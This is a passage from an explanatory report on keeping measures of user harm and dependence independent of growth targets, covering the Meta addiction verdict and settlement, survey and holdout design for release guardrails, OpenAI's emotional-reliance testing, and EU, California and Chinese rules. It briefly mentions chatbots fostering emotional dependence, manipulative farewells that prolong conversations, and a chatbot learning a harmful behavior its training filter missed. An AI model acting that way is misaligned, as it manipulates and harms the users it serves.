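A Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube liable, in a $6 million verdict, for harming a young woman who said she became addicted to their platforms as a child. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that the judge let the verdict stand in June. Meta filed a notice of appeal in July, challenging the jury's finding that it designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being (Jamaica Gleaner's *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026)). The verdict covers only one person's case, so it doesn't show how many users the same designs have harmed.

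The states' federal case might have produced a fuller public record, but it ended less than ten days after the trial began in Oakland. In August, Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to settle with 52 attorneys general, so the jury never ruled on Volichenko's testimony, the like counts or the internal research. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) notes that Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing.

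Meta will now limit teenagers to two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram and block most features from midnight to 6 a.m. By default, it will also hide like counts and show a break prompt after every 15 minutes. PBS News quotes Béjar, the first witness at the trial, comparing the time limit to allowing two hours of cigarettes a day. He expects some teenagers to be distressed and still craving more when they reach the limit.

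The two-hour limit will also make the logs harder to interpret, because they will show two hours both for a teenager who would have stayed for six and for one who was about to leave anyway. Meta could instead count how often people try to get back in after the app locks them out, which is closer to a measure of craving than total time is. That count would still miss people who switch to other apps, and Meta states in *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) that teenagers restricted on one app move to another.

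Meta used this argument to urge TikTok and YouTube to accept the same rules, and about $5 billion of the settlement depends on rivals doing so. The competitive problem is real, though skeptics see Meta's appeal as an attempt to burden its competitors. Turley's "Code Orange" was also a response to that problem. A manager who accepts less engagement to protect users' health has to explain the loss to colleagues who can see a rival gaining.

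### Why failures dominate the record

These cases show that large companies can let growth measures override warnings, but not how often they do. If OpenAI had listened to Model Behavior and shelved HH, there would have been no public complaints, no apology and probably no newspaper investigation. Plaintiffs' lawyers also choose the internal messages that help their case and leave out a very large number that don't.

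Suppose companies face 100 such conflicts and protect users in 80 of them. If the public hears about half of the 20 failures and one in 20 of the successes, it will know of ten failures and four successes. Failures would make up 71% of the known cases, although the true rate was 20%. The real failure rate could also be far higher than the known cases suggest, because when employees never look for harm, there is no warning to overrule.

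Meta sharply cut back internal research and data sharing after Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked documents in 2021, according to Platformer. When a company studies how its product hurts people, it creates evidence that plaintiffs can later use against it.

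## Keeping harm measures independent of growth targets

A company that fears lawsuits has reason to stop measuring harm, and its staff may be tempted to make the measurements look good so they can meet growth targets. A harm measure will last only if the people who want growth can't redefine, ignore or abolish it. That takes several safeguards, because each prevents a different failure and can be evaded in its own way.

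### The parts of an independent measure

| Arrangement | Failure it prevents | How a company can evade it |
|---|---|---|
| A team outside product development owns the measure and reports to the board | Product managers redefine or drop a measure that embarrasses them | Cut the team's budget or break it up |
| The measure plays no part in model training or staff bonuses | The number improves while the harm continues | Reward something closely related to it |
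| The company fixes a limit before each test | Staff see the result and then decide that the harm is acceptable | Set a limit so loose that nothing fails |
| Surveys go to random users, including people who have left | Harmed people disappear from the data | Send invitations that few people will answer |
| A random group keeps the old version for months | Slow or accumulating harm goes unnoticed | End the comparison early |
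| The team can stop a release | Managers hear a warning and go ahead anyway | Call the change too minor to need review |
| Outsiders can examine the data | The company publishes only flattering results | Provide summaries instead of data, and provide them late |

Companies should keep a harm measure out of bonuses, even bonuses meant to reward staff for reducing dependence. Staff could earn the money by changing who gets the survey, which is easier than changing the product. If the survey results can stop a release, people who want the release face some of the same temptation, so they should not run the survey.

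Training creates a similar problem. For example, Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned a harmful behavior that the filter on its training data missed. A company can still train its chatbot to discourage dependence, but it should judge the result with a measure it did not use in training.

How the survey reaches people matters as much as its questions. If it pops up inside the app on a random day, someone who opens the app 30 days a month is ten times as likely to see it as someone who opens it three days a month. A product change that makes people return more often would then also change who answers. The harm team can avoid this by emailing a random sample of everyone who was in the test on its first day, whether or not they still use the product. Many will not reply, but the team can at least check whether reply rates differ between the test groups.

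A holdout is a group that stays on the old version. The music service Pandora ran a similar test with advertising, giving almost 35 million listeners different amounts of it for 21 months. The effect on listening was three times as large as a one-month test would have shown. Dependence may also build up slowly, so a short test could miss most of it. Members of a holdout go without improvements, but the company should still give them urgent safety fixes, even though this makes the comparison less clean.

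### A release that raises return frequency by 3%

Suppose a company wants its chatbot to begin each day by asking about something the user mentioned earlier. Some people will enjoy this, and others may feel obliged to answer. Before the test, the harm team writes down a rule that after three months it will survey users with and without the feature about loss of control, distress when they can't use the chatbot, and damage to the rest of their lives. Anyone who scores above a set cut-off will count as dependent. The company can release the feature only if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the increase in the share of dependent users is below 0.3 percentage points. If the first survey is too imprecise, the team may run one larger survey.

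The company can measure the change in usage with little extra effort because it already logs activity. If users without the feature are active 12 days a month on average, with a standard deviation of 9 days, a 3% rise brings the average to 12.36 days, a difference of 0.04 standard deviations. A test needs about 15.7/*d*² people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting the 3% rise would therefore take about 9,800 people per group, and the logs already cover millions.

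The survey needs far more people. If 3% of users are dependent, a rise to 3.3% is a difference of about 0.017 standard deviations. The required sample grows with the inverse square of the difference, so detecting this one takes about 53,000 respondents in each group. If one person in 20 replies, the company must invite more than a million people per group.

The company starts with a smaller survey, and the results are as follows.

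| Measurement | Without feature | With feature | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active days a month, from the logs of a million users per group | 12.00 | 12.36 | +0.36 | 0.34 to 0.38 |
| Dependent users, from 20,000 replies per group | 3.00% | 3.15% | +0.15 points | −0.19 to 0.49 |
| Dependent users, from 200,000 replies per group | 3.00% | 3.18% | +0.18 points | 0.07 to 0.29 |

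After the first survey, the true increase in dependence could be as large as 0.49 points, which is over the limit, so the company delays the release, even though a product manager could truthfully report that dependence had not increased significantly. If the rule had required proof of harm to stop a release, the company could have released the feature at once, and an even smaller survey would have made that easier. Requiring evidence that any harm is below the limit gives the company a reason to survey enough people.

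The second survey shows that the feature probably does make some people dependent, but the upper end of the interval is 0.29 points, just inside the limit, so the rule allows the release. With 100 million users, an increase of 0.18 points would mean 180,000 more dependent people. Anyone who finds that unacceptable should have argued for a lower limit before the test. The company could also have required evidence that the feature benefits users, such as people judging it worth having a month later.

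Ten releases like this one would raise dependence from 3% to 4.8%, even though each stayed within the limit. Comparing users with a holdout group that received none of the ten would show the total increase.

A product team could also keep submitting versions of a harmful feature until one passes by chance. If a feature raises dependence by exactly 0.3 points, a single test will wrongly pass it 2.5% of the time. If the team submits 20 slightly different versions that are equally harmful, and each gets one independent test, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. The harm team should therefore count attempts and require stronger evidence as the number grows.

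The second survey required about four million invitations per group, which only the largest companies could send. A smaller company could pay people to reply, survey the same people before and after, or compare the groups by running a detector on their conversations. The company would need to check the detector against a survey for each release, since the detector's false-alarm rate may change.

### What companies have tried

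Limits of this kind can stop releases. Airbnb wrote in 2021 that its guardrail metrics flagged about 25 experiments a month, and that it stopped about five of them after discussion. But those guardrails protected metrics important to the business, such as revenue, so the example doesn't show that a company would accept similar limits to protect its users' mental health.

OpenAI has moved some way towards keeping harm measures independent of growth targets. In early 2025, according to the company, the tests that could block a ChatGPT release dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it was adding emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for future models.

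In that test, a language model grades the chatbot's replies against OpenAI's policy on unhealthy emotional dependence. The failure rate fell from 49.3% for the August version of GPT-5 to 2.4% for the October version. OpenAI cautions that these failure rates don't represent ordinary use.

That is a large improvement in what ChatGPT writes, but the test doesn't measure what happens to users. Someone could come to depend on a chatbot that advises them every evening to call a friend. OpenAI also trained the model, wrote the policy and ran the test. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk* points out that the usage estimates published with the update came from OpenAI's own categories and grading methods, with no independent audit.

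OpenAI also set up an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI in October 2025, with eight outside researchers and clinicians. The council can advise OpenAI on what healthy use looks like, but OpenAI still makes the decisions, so the council would not have had the power to stop the April 2025 update.

### Do separate teams lose influence?

A common objection to an independent harm team is that it will have little influence. Product teams may see it as an obstacle, tell it about new features late, and persuade managers to overrule it. Facebook's civic integrity team worked on election misinformation and related harms. In December 2020, weeks after the US presidential election, the company dissolved the team and moved its members to other teams. Facebook said it was integrating their work into a larger organization, but Frances Haugen, who had been on the team, called it a betrayal.

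Facebook's explanation has some merit, because a specialist who works beside designers can change a feature before it is built. The case concerned elections, but it shows how easily a company can remove a separate team that has no protection. It doesn't show whether the staff achieved more or less after the reorganization.

The "three lines" model used by banks partly answers the objection. The staff who run the business manage the risks they take, separate risk and compliance staff set limits and check them, and internal auditors examine both and report to the board. A chatbot company could likewise put specialists in product teams to reduce dependence, and have a separate group measure whether they succeeded.

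The three lines model has a mixed record. In 2013, a British parliamentary commission concluded that it had given banks a false sense of security before the financial crisis, because risk and compliance staff lacked the status to challenge people who brought in revenue. The economists Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli found that large American banks with stronger risk management before the crisis had fewer bad loans during it. Their measure of strength included the chief risk officer's pay relative to the chief executive's. Cautious banks may both pay risk officers well and make fewer bad loans, but the two findings suggest that a separate team needs senior status to be useful.

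### What the law requires in Europe and California

The EU's Digital Services Act turns several of these arrangements into legal duties for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must have a compliance function separate from their operations, whose head reports directly to the management body and cannot be removed without its approval. They must also pay for a yearly independent audit and give approved researchers access to data for studying risks, including risks to mental well-being. The Act does not explicitly give the compliance head power to stop a release, and a companion app on which users talk only to the chatbot may not count as a platform.

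There is some evidence that regulators enforce these duties. The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. In February 2026, it reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's design was addictive and that the company had disregarded signs of compulsive use, including how often people opened the app and how long minors used it at night. TikTok rejected the finding. The Commission is treating frequent returns and night use as signs that should prompt a company to look for harm. TikTok was already subject to the audit and compliance duties, so those duties alone did not settle whether it had assessed the risk properly.

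*SB 243* (LegiScan, 2025), California's first companion chatbot law, contains no measure of dependence. It requires operators to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. A rise in referrals could mean that more users were in danger or that detection had improved, so the number will be hard to interpret.

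California's *SB 1119*, which the governor signed on September 10, 2026, replaces that law's duties towards known minors with a longer list (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). The old duties appear to end on January 1, 2027, but most of the new ones don't begin until July 1, so the state may have no legal requirement for break reminders during those six months.

From July, a California chatbot law will by default limit children to an hour per session and two hours a day, with no push notifications, and only a parent can change these settings. Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from discouraging breaks, suggesting that a child needs to return often, or encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support. Even OpenAI supported the law, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026).

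SB 1119 also requires operators to assess risks before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot. The bill's author had earlier described a plan for yearly assessments (Office of Senator Padilla). Under the final text, a company that does not change its chatbot does not have to assess it again, even if its users are becoming more dependent. A company could also avoid an assessment by arguing that an update does not "materially" change how the chatbot works.

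By 2029, and every two years after that, outside auditors must examine chatbots that allow children. Unless a separate bill on AI auditors takes effect, the law itself forbids operators from tying an auditor's pay to the results. Companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt until 2032, which leaves out many companion apps. The public will see only a high-level summary of each audit, although the attorney general can demand the full report for cause. The auditors check whether a company followed its policies, which it could do while using a poor measure of harm.

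### China's rules and the American inquiry

China's rules on human-like AI services, in force since July 15, 2026, address dependence directly and cover adults. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that providers must not induce emotional dependence or design a service to replace real social contact. They must let users leave on request without prolonging the conversation, which would rule out the manipulative farewells that De Freitas and colleagues tested. They must also warn users who show signs of excessive dependence, but a provider that looks less carefully for those signs will find fewer users to warn.

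China's AI companion rules require providers to file a safety assessment before launch and again when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment covers how long people use the service but, according to Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*, has no separate category for emotional dependence. Regulators will therefore have clearer information about session length than about the harm they want to prevent.

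The rules cap fines at 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), but regulators can also suspend a service. ByteDance's Doubao and its rival Qwen, which had about 345 million and 166 million monthly users, shut down their user-built characters when the rules took effect. Smaller apps kept running. Just Security describes users who had only ten days' notice of the closure mourning characters modelled on dead relatives. Some parents were relieved. It is too early to tell whether the rules have reduced dependence or moved it to other apps.

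In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies to explain how their chatbots affect children and teenagers. The FTC (2025) asked how the companies make money from engagement, how they test for negative effects before and after release, and how they use what people tell their chatbots. The orders were part of a study with no specific law enforcement purpose. Just Security found that nearly a year later, the orders had led to no rule, settlement or enforcement action.

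In October 2026, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic separate legal demands about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). The demands could lead to lawsuits and may bring out internal documents about harm, but dependence is not their stated focus.

### Keeping harm flags away from marketing

A list of people who can't stop using a chatbot would be valuable to the company's sales staff, because those people are likely to accept a higher price or respond to a reminder. Using the list this way would exploit the dependence it was meant to detect. The team that measures harm should therefore not share which users it has flagged, and the company should bar the use of those flags in advertising, pricing and attempts to win back former users.

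SB 1119 offers children partial protection. Companies may use a child's personal information from a chatbot only to provide or maintain a service the child asked for, to protect safety, or to meet legal needs. A company could still argue that a warmer personality is part of the service. China's rules require separate consent before a company trains models on sensitive personal information from conversations, but that requirement doesn't cover other uses of a flag.

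Companies should be allowed to use a dependence flag to reduce the pressure on a user to return, but never to increase it. A complete ban on personalization would go too far, because it would prevent a company from sending a dependent user fewer notifications or making the chatbot less clingy.

Even if a company restricts access to harm flags, it can easily target dependent users by accident, because its notification system can learn from the raw logs who responds at 2 a.m. Auditors would therefore need to check who receives the reminders as well as who has access to the flags. They could use a confidential survey so that the company never learns which users are dependent.

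### Privacy and the choice to use a chatbot heavily

The best evidence of dependence is often in conversations where people also discuss their marriages and illnesses. Monitoring those conversations creates records that could leak, come out in court or be wrong. ChatGPT now carries "safety summaries", short notes about possible danger, from one conversation into later ones. In more than 4,000 evaluations, OpenAI gave these summaries an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy. Despite that good score, some presumably contain mistakes, which can affect how ChatGPT treats someone in a later conversation.

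Much of this monitoring is unnecessary for deciding on a release, because the company needs only group totals. It can survey people who agree to take part, or have a classifier count warning signs and then delete each person's labels. A company could check the classifier for mistakes, which OpenAI's study with MIT could not do, by asking a few hundred volunteers for permission to read their conversations.

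Helping a particular person requires identifying them, which is easier to justify when someone is in immediate danger than when they merely chat a lot. To help with dependence, the company could offer everyone time limits and a private questionnaire, and let people decide whether to share their results.

A guardrail on releases restricts the company and leaves users free to keep chatting, which addresses the other objection, that adults are entitled to spend their evenings as they like. The guardrail's survey should count people who say they have lost control of their use or neglected things they care about, but not heavy users who are content.

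Some cases will remain disputed. A housebound person may see fewer people because of a companion chatbot and still call the chatbot the best part of the day. Researchers could ask such people whether they would choose to use it less, as Allcott and colleagues did by offering phone users time limits, and accept their answers. Dunn suspects a cycle of loneliness, which is a reason to ask them again later.

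The closures in China are a warning that abruptly removing a chatbot can cause people who already depend on it the distress that the rules were meant to prevent. When a company finds that an existing feature creates dependence, it could first stop offering the feature to new users and give current users months to adjust, with the option to leave sooner.
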